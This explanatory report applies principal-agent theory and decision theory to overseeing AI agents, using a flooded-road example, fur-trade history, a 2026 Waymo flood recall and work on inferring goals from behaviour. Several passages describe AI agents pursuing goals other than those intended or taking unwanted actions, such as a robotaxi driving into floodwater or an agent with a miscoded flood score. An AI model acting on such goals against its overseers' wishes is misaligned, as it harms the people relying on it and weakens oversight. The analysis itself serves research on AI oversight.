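# Predicting an Agent's Bad Decisions from a Distance: What an Overseer with Little Information Can Foresee

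## The overseer, the agent and what counts as a bad decision

People usually delegate a decision to whoever knows most about it. Shareholders leave decisions to managers, patients to surgeons, and companies increasingly to software. Economists call the party that delegates the *principal* and the party that acts the *agent*, and they study how a principal can get good service from an agent whose wishes or knowledge differ from its own. *Overseer* is a plainer word for the principal, and it fits here because this report is more about judging the agent's choices than paying for them.

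When an agent's choice looks bad to an overseer with little information, it may be bad, or the agent may have seen something the overseer has not. Whether such an overseer can ever predict a bad choice is a question for decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty), economics, and AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a bad choice.

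### Two distant overseers

The British crown chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670, and for the next century the company bought furs, mainly beaver, at posts around Hudson Bay run by salaried managers. The partners in London were thousands of miles away and could not oversee the growing number of transactions themselves, according to a University of Oxford case study. Historians have argued that slow communication left chartered companies unable to control their managers. Carlos and Nicholas (1990) disagree. In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, they argue that the company understood the problem and addressed it with employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited its aims.

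Much of the information that reached London about a post was coarse and old. The economic historians Carlos and Lewis work from the company's yearly counts of skins, an unbroken series that starts in 1700 for the post at Fort Albany. At York Factory, another post, the count for 1742 was 38,791 beaver skins. Nobody in London could tell from that number how many beaver remained in the country behind the fort, or which bargains the manager had turned down.

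The managers could not see everything either. The European fur market shrank and changed during the Napoleonic wars, and Scott Stephen finds that the company's agents in the field had neither the information nor the incentive to adapt the trade to it.

In a recent case, software took the manager's place. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the American road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The flood swept it into a creek in San Antonio, but nobody was hurt, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). That same day Waymo remotely barred its 3,791 cars from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of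 floods on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. A month later, Waymo suspended service in six cities after its cars drove on flooded roads in Atlanta, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

The people who set the restrictions had forecasts, alerts and a map, while the car had the water in front of it. They still judged that they could foresee where the car would make bad decisions.

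### The road example

A small invented case keeps the essentials of both. A delivery agent, say the software that routes a van, chooses each morning between a fast road and a slow one. The fast road runs beside a river and floods on 30% of days. The agent has a reading from a river gauge. The overseer sits in an office far away and knows the 30%, and nothing about this particular morning. Both of them value the outcomes like this:

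| | Fast road is dry | Fast road is flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Take the fast road | +10 | −20 |
| Take the slow road | +4 | +4 |

A utility function gives each outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes that the function's owner prefers. Utility is different from money, though money often affects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells an example of Bernoulli's from 1738, in which it is sensible for a rich man but not a pauper to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, because the same amount of money matters differently to each.

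The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In symbols, for an act $A$ with possible outcomes $o$,

$$EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of the outcome if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is its utility. On the overseer's information the fast road is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The slow road is worth 4 whatever the river does. An overseer who had to choose for the van every morning, with only the 30% to go on, would send it down the slow road and be right to.

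Let $p$ be the chance of a flood. The fast road is worth 10(1 − $p$) − 20$p$, or 10 − 30$p$, which equals the other road's value of 4 when $p$ is 0.2. So the fast road is better when the chance of a flood is below 20%, and the roads tie at exactly 20%.

That threshold depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. Suppose a flooded road had a utility of -5 instead of -20. The agent would still like a dry fast road best, the slow road next and a flooded road least, but the threshold would move to 40%. At a 30% chance of flood, the agent would now choose the fast road, which would have an expected utility of 5.5, compared with 4 for the slow road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about an umbrella, in which two utility functions rank the outcomes identically but recommend opposite choices at the same 60% chance of rain. An overseer who knows only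 how an agent ranks the outcomes therefore cannot work out where it will switch roads.

The gauge reading is the agent's private information, something the agent knows about the situation and the overseer does not. The fast road is worth 8.5 on a morning when the reading implies a 5% chance of flood, and −8 when it implies a 60% chance. The overseer values the road at 1 on both mornings because the overseer has only sparse information, meaning observations that are few, coarse or late, like London's yearly count of skins. The 30% is a base rate, the frequency of floods across all days.

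It can be hard to say what an AI agent's private information is. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, counts an agent as better placed when it has "better or different information than the principal", but it also treats it as an open scientific question how anyone could establish what an AI system knows. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that an overseer who could observe a system's internal states would still have no reliable way to infer its intent, and that the cost of monitoring will tend to preserve the information gap anyway.

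The same paper defends treating AI agents as maximisers of expected utility. It argues that the description should fit them better than it fits people, because developers train and deploy them to optimise an objective, while the theory mispredicts what people do in many real situations. But a trained system may pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. The recall report also doesn't show that a Waymo car computes anything like the table above. The expected-utility model is useful if it predicts what the agent will do, and a user has to check that case by case.

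### Four meanings of "irrational"

People who call a decision irrational may have any of these in mind:

- A mistake. The gauge reading puts the chance of flood at 50% and the agent takes the fast road anyway, for an expected −5, when the slow road offered 4.
- An unwanted choice. The chance is again 50%, but someone entered a flood in the agent's utility function as 0 instead of −20, so the fast road is worth 5 to the agent and −5 to the overseer.
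- A sound choice with an unlucky result. The chance is 5%, the agent takes the fast road, and the river floods it.
- A choice that is good at one step and bad overall. Each dry trip on the fast road gains 6 points over the slow one, and each wears down the embankment that keeps the river out.

A mistake is a choice with lower expected utility than another option the agent had, judged by the agent's own utility function and the information available to it. Including the available information makes this definition stricter than the standard some philosophers use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative theory of choice as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside whether desires are appropriate and beliefs reasonable. On that account, an agent that misreads high water as low and then takes the fast road has not acted irrationally, because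 its choice fits its belief. An overseer who loses a van this way will want to count the choice as a mistake, and the stricter definition does so because the correct reading was available to the agent.

An unwanted choice serves the agent's utility function well and the overseer's badly, even if the agent has made no error. Among people this is an ordinary conflict of interest. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an early comparison of AI alignment with the principal–agent problem, points out that employees bring their own desires to the job, whereas a designer who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. The paper concludes that misalignment in AI comes entirely from unequal information. Unlike the inequality about the gauge, this one concerns what the people want, which they more or less know but could not write down for the machine.

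LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats goals and information as separate sources of trouble. Even with identical incentives, he argues, unequal information can lead an agent to do what its principal does not want. The effect depends on who lacks the information. If the agent shares the overseer's goals and knows more, the overseer may dislike a choice only because it hasn't seen what the agent has, such as a gauge reading. Real harm is likelier when the agent lacks something the overseer knows, for instance that a dam upstream will open its gates at noon. The Hudson's Bay managers, similarly, knew European fur prices that their agents did not. The overseer can fix this by passing on the information, and it would be odd to call the agent irrational for not having it.

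An agent that takes the fast road every morning there is a 5% chance of flood will meet water on about one such morning in twenty. This is bad luck, and the agent should keep taking the road on such mornings.

The beaver trade shows how years that each look profitable can together deplete the animals the trade depends on. Carlos and Lewis report that at Fort Albany the company took in roughly 19,000 beaver skins a year between 1700 and 1720, and an average of nearly 23,000 in 1748 and 1749, when London prices were well above those of the 1710s. Each of those two years must have looked excellent. By 1756 the count was below 6,000, and in 1770 it was 3,600. Nobody counted the animals, so the depletion is inferred from the number of skins, with support from simulations using a standard population model. Carlos and Lewis trace the over-harvesting to the prices that Native trappers received and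 the nature of Native property rights in the animals, rather than blaming it all on the men who ran the posts.

This last kind of bad decision overlaps with the others. If the van's utility function covers the whole life of the embankment, an agent that wears the embankment out has made a mistake. If the function covers only today's delivery, the agent has done what its designers asked, but the result is still unwanted.

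Real cases can be hard to classify. The Waymo car detected the water and drove on, and the recall report to NHTSA gives no cause. The software may have underestimated the chance of trouble, which would be a mistake. Or it may have treated stopping on a 40 mph road as worse than its owners would have, which would make driving on an unwanted choice. One event cannot rule out bad luck either, though the company's decision to recall the whole fleet suggests that it saw a fault in how the software chooses.

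### Predicting a choice and judging it

Expected utility theory is used both as a predictive theory, to forecast what an agent will do, and as a normative theory, to set a standard for what an agent should do. These uses are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates them, and notes that the theory's failures to predict human behaviour do not settle whether people ought to follow it.

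To predict which road the agent will take, the overseer needs to know the agent's beliefs and goals, meaning how likely it thinks a flood is and how it scores the outcomes. The forecast doesn't depend on whether those beliefs are true or those goals are good. To predict that the road will be a poor choice, the overseer also needs a standard of comparison, so it must choose whose utilities and whose probabilities to use. If it uses its own 30% chance of a flood, the fast road always looks poor, at 1 against 4. But the fast road may be worth 8.5 that same morning given the gauge reading, which is the better guide if the agent shares the overseer's goals, reads the gauge correctly and calculates without error.

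The expected-utility standard is open to some dispute. A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Risk aversion could matter in the road example. At a 10% chance of flood, the fast road is worth 7, so an agent that sticks to the slow road makes a mistake by the expected-utility standard. Someone who thinks it is rational to give the worst outcome extra weight might disagree.

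An overseer who knows the agent's goals and has a standard for judging its decisions can sometimes foresee a bad decision without seeing the gauge. For example, the agent whose utility function has 0 for a flood prefers the fast road whenever 10(1 − $p$) is more than 4, which is whenever the chance of a flood is below 60%. The overseer wants it to take that road only when the chance is below 20%. An overseer who learns of that one wrong entry can predict in advance that the agent will take the fast road against the overseer's wishes on every morning when the reading puts the chance between 20% and 60%, although only the agent can tell which mornings those will be.

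## Why a less informed overseer should usually expect the agent to be right

Suppose the van's software shares the overseer's utility function, knows everything the overseer knows, and can also read the river gauge. The overseer can then prove, without seeing the gauge, that the expected utility of the software's choice is at least as high as that of any choice the overseer could make. So an overseer who predicts a mistake needs a reason to think that one of the proof's assumptions is false.

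### The proof

With a perfect gauge, the agent always knows whether the fast road is flooded. On the 70% of mornings when the road is dry, the agent takes it, and the trip is worth 10. On the other 30%, it takes the slow road, and the trip is worth 4. The overseer can calculate from the office that the agent's trips will be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average. The overseer's own best choice, the slow road every morning, is worth 4 per trip.

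Real gauges make errors. Suppose this one shows only "high" or "low", and is right 80% of the time on both flooded and dry mornings. It then reads low on 62% of mornings, when the chance of a flood is just under 10%, so the agent takes the fast road. After a high reading the chance is about 63%, so the agent takes the slow road. The average is 5.92, still well above 4.

If the gauge were right only 60% of the time, the chance of a flood after a low reading would be 22%, above the 20% threshold. An agent that knew the gauge was this poor would take the slow road whatever the reading and get exactly 4, so the gauge would do it no harm.

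The proof works for any gauge and any set of options. Let $e$ be a reading, $P(e)$ the overseer's probability that the gauge will show it, $a_e$ the option the agent picks when the gauge shows $e$, and $b$ any option the overseer could name.

1. Whatever the reading, the agent could have picked $b$. It maximises expected utility, so its actual pick is worth at least as much as $b$ given that reading.
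2. The overseer doesn't know the reading, so it averages over all of them, weighting each by its probability. The agent's pick is at least as good as $b$ at every reading, so it is at least as good on average.
3. The average value of $b$ over all the readings is the same as the value of $b$ on the overseer's information. For the fast road and the 80% gauge, this is 0.62 × 7.10 − 0.38 × 8.95 = 1, which is what the overseer thought the fast road was worth all along.

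In symbols:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,EU(a_e \mid e)\;\ge\;\sum_e P(e)\,EU(b \mid e)\;=\;EU(b)$$

The agent does strictly better than $b$ if there is any chance of a reading at which some other option beats $b$.

Step 1 requires the agent to maximise exactly, using the overseer's utilities. Step 2 uses the overseer's probabilities, so the agent must start from them and revise them correctly when it sees the gauge. The agent must also know whatever the overseer knows. Otherwise the overseer could name a rule the agent cannot follow, such as taking the slow road on days when the dam upstream opens its gates.

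The result is about averages, and an overseer can easily misread the agent's record. With the 80% gauge, the agent drives into a flood on 6 mornings in every 100. An overseer who sent the van down the slow road every day would never have a van flooded. Anyone who counted only flooded vans would think the overseer was the better judge, even though the agent scores nearly 2 points more per trip.

The proof also doesn't cover errors that the agent and the overseer share. Suppose both believe that the river floods on 30% of mornings, but it now floods on half of them. The agent's average with the 80% gauge falls from 5.92 to 4, no better than always taking the slow road. The overseer can't foresee this drop because it has the same false belief.

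### From one decision-maker to two

The theorem was originally about one person. Philosophers wanted to explain why someone should gather more evidence before deciding, when they could act on the probabilities they already have. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known answer in 1967. He proved that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Torsell finds an earlier version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and says that Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note. Graves also credits L. J. Savage, who gave a demonstration in 1954 (*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, 1989).

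Good compares a person who decides now with the same person after an observation. When the decision is delegated, the overseer is like the person before the observation, and the agent is like the person after it. Someone who walks down to look at a gauge can normally count on keeping the same goals and remembering what they knew when they set out. An overseer can't assume that an agent has the same goals or knows everything the overseer knows, so conditions that seem trivial in Good's setting matter a lot here.

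The argument also assumes that the evidence is free. A perfect gauge adds 4.2 points per trip to the 4 that the overseer could get alone, and the 80% gauge adds 1.92. If the agent's fee or the time it takes outweighs that gain, the overseer should skip the agent and send the van down the slow road.

Good assumed that the decision-maker learns something for certain, such as that the gauge reads high. An agent looking through fog might be only 70% sure of that. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for revising beliefs on such uncertain evidence, called probability kinematics. Graves proves that free information still never lowers expected utility for an agent that follows this rule. However, Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not generalise to agents with imprecise beliefs.

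### What it means to know more

It isn't always clear which of two parties knows more. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compares sources of data, which he calls experiments, and starts from a definition he credits to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if a decision-maker can use it to achieve anything the other makes achievable, whatever losses are at stake. Li and Zhou (2015), in *Blackwell’s Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, say that the more informative experiment is the one with the higher value for all expected-utility maximisers. They show that this equivalence also holds for many people who dislike uncertainty more than expected utility theory allows, provided they can commit to a plan in advance.

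The ranking is easy to apply when one source is a noisy copy of the other. The 80% gauge gives the same information as a perfect gauge that someone misreads one morning in five, so the perfect gauge is better for every user. If the overseer learns about the river only by hearing the agent's reading over a bad telephone line, the agent knows more in Blackwell's sense. The overseer can conclude this without knowing what the roads are worth.

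Many pairs of sources have no ranking. Suppose gauge A never misses a flood but gives a false alarm on 30% of dry mornings, while gauge B never gives a false alarm but misses 30% of floods. With the utilities in the road example, an agent averages 6.94 with gauge A and 6.04 with gauge B. If a flooded road had a utility of −5 instead of −20, the agent would still average 6.94 with gauge A but would average 7.39 with gauge B, so which gauge is better depends on how bad a flood is. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that when there are only two possible states, such as flooded and dry, these two kinds of error are enough to describe the comparison.

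The proof applies only when the agent has all the overseer's information, plus whatever it sees for itself. An overseer with gauge A therefore shouldn't assume that an agent with only gauge B is a better judge, even if B is newer and more expensive. The overseer can often fix this by sending the agent the readings from gauge A.

### Agents that are efficient relative to an observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, calls an agent *efficient* relative to an observer, within a domain, if it makes no real errors there that the observer could systematically predict. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains alignment and mathematics, divides the idea into two parts.

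Epistemic efficiency is about estimates. A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people, might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but it would be strange to expect it to overestimate the number by 10%. The system could use any reasoning that led a person to expect that error to correct its estimate.

The agent's decisions are like prices in a heavily traded market. Share prices can be wrong, and they sometimes fall sharply when traders find out. But according to Arbital, anyone who thinks they can reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of large American companies a month ahead is mistaken. If a simple rule for selling options makes steady money, that is probably because it will occasionally lose everything it has gained.

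An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. A modern chess program meets this standard for most people. When it makes a move that looks bad to them, the sensible conclusion is that the move is better than it looks or the one they expected is worse, rather than that the program is biased toward keeping its pawns.

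Arbital limits the chess claim to ordinary players and allows that a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* makes the stronger claim that people without machine help can no longer detect any systematic tendency in a chess engine to prefer moves for reasons other than winning. If Anyone Builds It's *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* describes how people who see Magnus Carlsen make an apparently bad move look for what they have missed. Such respect rarely extends beyond one field, and the same piece adds that nobody has a worldwide reputation for never doing stupid things in general.

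Efficiency mostly lets an observer predict what the agent won't do. An example on Arbital is a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Someone argues that it will follow plan X, but an observer can think of plan Y, which would produce more. The observer should predict that the machine won't follow X. It might not follow Y either, because it may have found something better still. If it does follow X, then either Y has a flaw that the observer missed or X will produce more paperclips than the observer expected.

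An agent can be efficient without sharing anyone's goals. The agent that scores a flood as 0 could be perfectly efficient and would still take the fast road against the overseer's wishes. The proof also shows that an agent is free of predictable mistakes under conditions that an overseer can try to check, whereas just calling the agent "efficient" gives no reason to believe it is.

Even experienced decision-makers with large resources can fail the test. Arbital points out that a company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive or reverses some other mistake that many traders had recognised for years. Traders who spot a mispriced share can profit by trading on it, which helps correct the price. They had no way to profit from correcting the company's decision, so the mistake lasted. An overseer should therefore be slow to treat a company, or any other single agent, like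 a market price.

### Predicting the result without the choice

An overseer can be confident that an agent will do well without knowing what it will do. With the perfect gauge, the overseer knows only that there is a 70% chance the agent will take the fast road tomorrow, but it can be certain that the van won't meet a flood.

If we replaced the agent with a program that ignores the gauge and picks the fast road at random on 70% of mornings, the overseer's forecast of tomorrow's road would stay the same. But the overseer would expect a much worse result, because the random program averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 per trip, compared with 8.2 for the agent.

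AI alignment researchers call this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. So people who write a program that plays better than they do cannot predict its exact moves unaided. As the program gets stronger, they become more sure that it will win, even though they become less sure of its next move.

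The van's overseer is uncertain for a different reason than the weaker chess player, who sees the same board as the stronger player but lacks the skill to find the best move. The overseer can do all the necessary arithmetic but doesn't have the gauge reading. With the reading, the overseer could predict the agent's choice exactly.

A commenter on Arbital objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. The commenter accepts that this would take too long to be feasible, and the principle applies only to prediction without machine help. But the objection has some practical force, because an overseer who has a copy of a software agent could run it on another computer. Even then, an overseer running a copy of the van's software couldn't predict this morning's choice without this morning's reading.

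### Is efficiency too much to assume?

A commenter on the efficiency entry objects that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. The commenter takes efficiency to mean roughly that a system is smarter than people in every way, whereas people usually discuss systems that are smarter in only some ways. On this view, nothing important about safety changes when a system becomes smarter in every way. The commenter adds that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier.

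The reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. But it defends efficiency as plausible to expect from a system with enough raw cognitive power, citing market prices and superhuman game-playing as precedents. It argues that a system efficient in no domain couldn't play superhuman chess. It also gives a short answer to people who predict that a highly capable AI will take some action even though they can think of a better way to reach the same goal.

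Another comment contains an attempted proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that an AI would correct any bias it knew about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting its own errors. If people could foresee an error, the AI could foresee it too, and would already have corrected it. But this definition assumes the system is better than people at the task in question, so the proof won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

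The objection seems right for an overseer of a particular agent. The van's software may read the gauge far better than anyone in the office and still be bad at noticing that a bridge on the slow road has closed. The reply gives good reasons to expect efficiency in some domains, but the overseer has to find out which ones.

### When a condition fails

A failed condition makes a predictable mistake possible but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the agent halves every flood chance. With the 80% gauge, it will think the chance is about 5% after a low reading and 32% after a high one. Both estimates are on the correct side of the 20% threshold, so it picks the right road every time. A more finely marked gauge might show a true chance of 30%. The agent would then believe 15% and take the fast road, for an expected value of 1 instead of 4.

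The overseer therefore needs to know both that the agent is biased and how large the bias is. An agent with a known fault may still be a better judge than the overseer, so predicting some of its mistakes is not enough to justify overriding it.

The table lists the conditions of the proof. For each condition, it gives the bad choices an overseer could predict if that condition failed, and the fact the overseer would need to know to predict them.

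| Condition | What becomes predictable if it fails | What the overseer must know | Road example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Unwanted choices wherever the two utility functions favour different options | How the agent's utilities differ from its own | The agent scores a flood as 0, so it takes the fast road when the chance of a flood is between 20% and 60% |
| Wider information | Choices that would be good if not for something the agent doesn't know | Which relevant fact the agent lacks | The agent doesn't know that the dam will open, so it trusts a low reading and drives into the flood |
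| Sound beliefs | Mistakes in a consistent direction | The direction and size of the bias | The agent halves every flood chance, so it takes the fast road when the true chance is between 20% and 40% |
| Exact maximisation | The same shortcut whenever the calculation is too long or too hard | What the shortcut is | The software takes the fast road whenever it runs out of time, for an expected 1 instead of 4 if the delays have nothing to do with the river |

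## Working out the agent's goals and limits from a few choices

To predict that the van's software will choose badly, the overseer has to know what is wrong with it, such as a bad entry in its utility function or a bias in its beliefs. Sometimes the people who built it can tell the overseer. Otherwise the overseer has to work it out from the software's past choices, which are weak evidence of the reasons behind them.

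### The circularity

Suppose the records show that the van has met a flood on 25% of its fast trips, over enough trips to rule out luck. If a flood is worth −20 to the agent, those trips were worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 on average. The slow road would have given 4 each time, so the agent is making mistakes. But if a flood is no worse than −14 to the agent, the same record gives no sign of a mistake, because the fast trips average at least 4.

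The overseer might try to settle this by inferring the agent's utilities from its choices. Since the agent keeps taking the fast road, the overseer would conclude that a flood is no worse than −14 to it. Economists call preferences inferred this way *revealed preferences*, and the inference assumes that the agent chooses rationally. An overseer who assumes this about every choice will never find a mistake, because each choice that looks bad will be taken as evidence of unusual tastes.

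False beliefs make an agent's goals harder to work out from its choices. Two agents might read the same gauge but differ in their beliefs and values. The first gives a flood its proper value of −20 but halves every flood chance. The second has accurate beliefs but gives a flood a value of only −5. When the true chance is $p$, the first agent thinks the fast road is worth 10 − 30($p$/2), which equals the second agent's estimate of 10 − 15$p$. Both agents take the fast road whenever the true chance is below 40%, so the overseer could watch them for years without telling them apart.

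The two agents need different repairs, however. The first agent's bad choices are mistakes, so better flood estimates would end them. That wouldn't work for the second agent, which makes unwanted choices even though none of its estimates are wrong.

The overseer might be able to tell the agents apart by making each choose between a road that is certain to be flooded and a detour worth −15. An agent that values a flood at −20 ought to take the detour. But if the first agent halves the probability of certain events too, it will value the flooded road at −10 and drive in, as the second agent would. The experiment works only if the overseer already knows something about the form of the bias.

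### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$. The policy specifies what the agent does in every situation, and the planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who sees the policy wants to split it into $R$ and $p$, so that $p(R) = \pi$.

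For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, there is a planner that turns the reward function into $\pi$, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce $\pi$. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward function. This holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly, so watching the agent for longer can't help rule any out.

When several explanations fit the data, people usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be. Applied to the van, they are:

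- The agent wants nothing and just follows its policy.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does. Every action in the policy scores 1, every other action scores 0, and the agent picks the highest score.
- The agent has the opposite scores and always picks the lowest.

The absurd explanations are short because each takes only a few lines of code to build from the policy. The policy takes only a few lines to build from any correct explanation, by running the planner on the reward function. So no correct explanation can be much shorter than the absurd ones.

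Another explanation also fits the van's behaviour exactly, with every score reversed and the planner seeking the worst result instead of the best. Its program is barely longer than the true one, so an observer who relies on a preference for simplicity can't even tell whether the van rates floods as good or bad.

The weaker part of the case is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the absurd ones. Human biases are detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to say why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A software agent may be much simpler. "Halves every flood chance" takes one line to write, but its mirror image would be just as short, so length would not show which explanation is true.

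### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. An overseer needs such assumptions too. The table shows what several would imply about an agent that takes the fast road whenever the chance of a flood is below 40%.

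| Assumption | Conclusion about the agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| It is rational and its beliefs are accurate | A flood is worth −5 to it | The overseer can never find a mistake |
| It has the utility function its designers wrote | It underestimates floods | The conclusion is wrong if training gave it other goals |
| It makes the same errors as in trials where the overseer knew its goal | It halves flood chances, if it did so in the trials | The overseer needs such trials, and the errors may change outside them |
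| Its program means what its labels suggest | Whatever the flood entry and the flood estimate turn out to be | Labels can mislead, and many systems have no readable program |

The third assumption has proved hard to use. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward function in two separate steps but ran into significant practical problems, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

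The last assumption can be made about software in a way that it can't about people. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate it with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. A program for the first Alice calls if her cards give her more than an even chance of winning, and a program for the second calls if Bob's manner suggests she has less than an even chance. Anyone who can read the program can tell which motive Alice has, as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance.

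### Treating errors as noise

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's goals from its actions, usually assume that the agent is roughly rational and that its errors are random. Their standard formula makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,EU(A)}}{\sum_B e^{\alpha\,EU(B)}}$$

The sum covers all the options. The number $\alpha$ controls the noise. When $\alpha$ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the agent comes closer to always picking the best option. Researchers call such an agent *Boltzmann-rational*.

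On a morning with a 25% chance of flood, the fast road is worth 2.5 and the slow road 4. With $\alpha$ = 1, the agent takes the fast road with probability $e^{2.5}/(e^{2.5} + e^{4})$, which is about 18%. With $\alpha$ = 2, that probability falls to about 5%. The agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

The overseer can then use the same formula to infer the agent's goals from its choices. If the agent scored a flood at only −5, the fast road would be worth 6.25 that morning, and the agent would take it 90% of the time. That makes a fast trip on such a morning about five times as likely as it would be if the agent scored a flood at −20, and three such trips about 120 times as likely. But with a noisier agent, at $\alpha$ = 0.1, three trips are only 1.7 times as likely. How much the overseer can learn from a few choices therefore depends on how noisy it assumes the agent to be.

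The bigger problem is that real errors often aren't random. If the agent has halved its flood estimates, it will keep taking the fast road at 25%, and the formula will make the overseer more and more confident that the agent doesn't mind floods. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's daily smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

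### Building in particular biases

Evans and colleagues instead build the biases into the model, including false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by 1 + $kd$, where $k$ sets how impatient the agent is. With $k$ = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent prefers $100 now. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and by day 30 it prefers the $100.

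The model includes two kinds of agent with this bias. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, so it sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The method starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, noise levels and kinds of discounting, and works out how probable each combination is given the agent's path.

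In one test, the agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A model without the bias inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The model with the bias gave a 0.59 probability that it preferred the café, because its detour on the café trip suggested it was trying to avoid temptation. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% (plus or minus 7 points) chose the café. That is too close to an even split to show that people reason as the model does. Human judgement is also an odd standard to use here, and the paper lists finding a better one as a priority.

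The method's ability to return several explanations is more useful to an overseer. If a noodle shop near the café is closed, the agent that took the long route may have been avoiding donuts, or it may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. These explanations could lead the overseer to predict different mistakes, so it would want to keep both in mind until another trip helps tell them apart.

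### Inferring how far the agent thinks ahead

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) try to fix another flaw in the noise formula. The formula makes the chance of an error depend only on how much better the best option is, not on how hard that option is to find. Suppose the van's software checks possible routes one at a time and stops at a deadline. It may check them all on a morning with three deliveries but only a fraction of them on a morning with thirty. The formula predicts the same error rate on both mornings if the routes differ in value by the same amount.

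Jacob and colleagues give each agent a *computation budget*, such as the number of steps it searches ahead, and infer this budget together with the agent's goals. They use methods that can stop at any point and return their best answer so far. A single long run therefore also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets, which keeps the computation needed for inference low.

They tested the idea in three settings:

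- In mazes with five exits, five simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of their next moves, against 20% for a noise model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The noise model found no significant difference between the agents.
- In a language game, one person described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. The data covered 46,994 rounds. Grouping players by skill, the budget model predicted the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the noise model 83.9%. A model that took words literally managed 83.3%.
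- In human chess games, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves when it grouped players by rating. The best existing approach, which adjusts how the search explores moves, predicted 43.8%.

The model predicted much better than the noise model in the mazes, where the simulated agents worked exactly as it assumed. With real people it predicted hardly any better, and in the language game it did slightly worse than the noise model (82.7% against 83.5%) when the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty.

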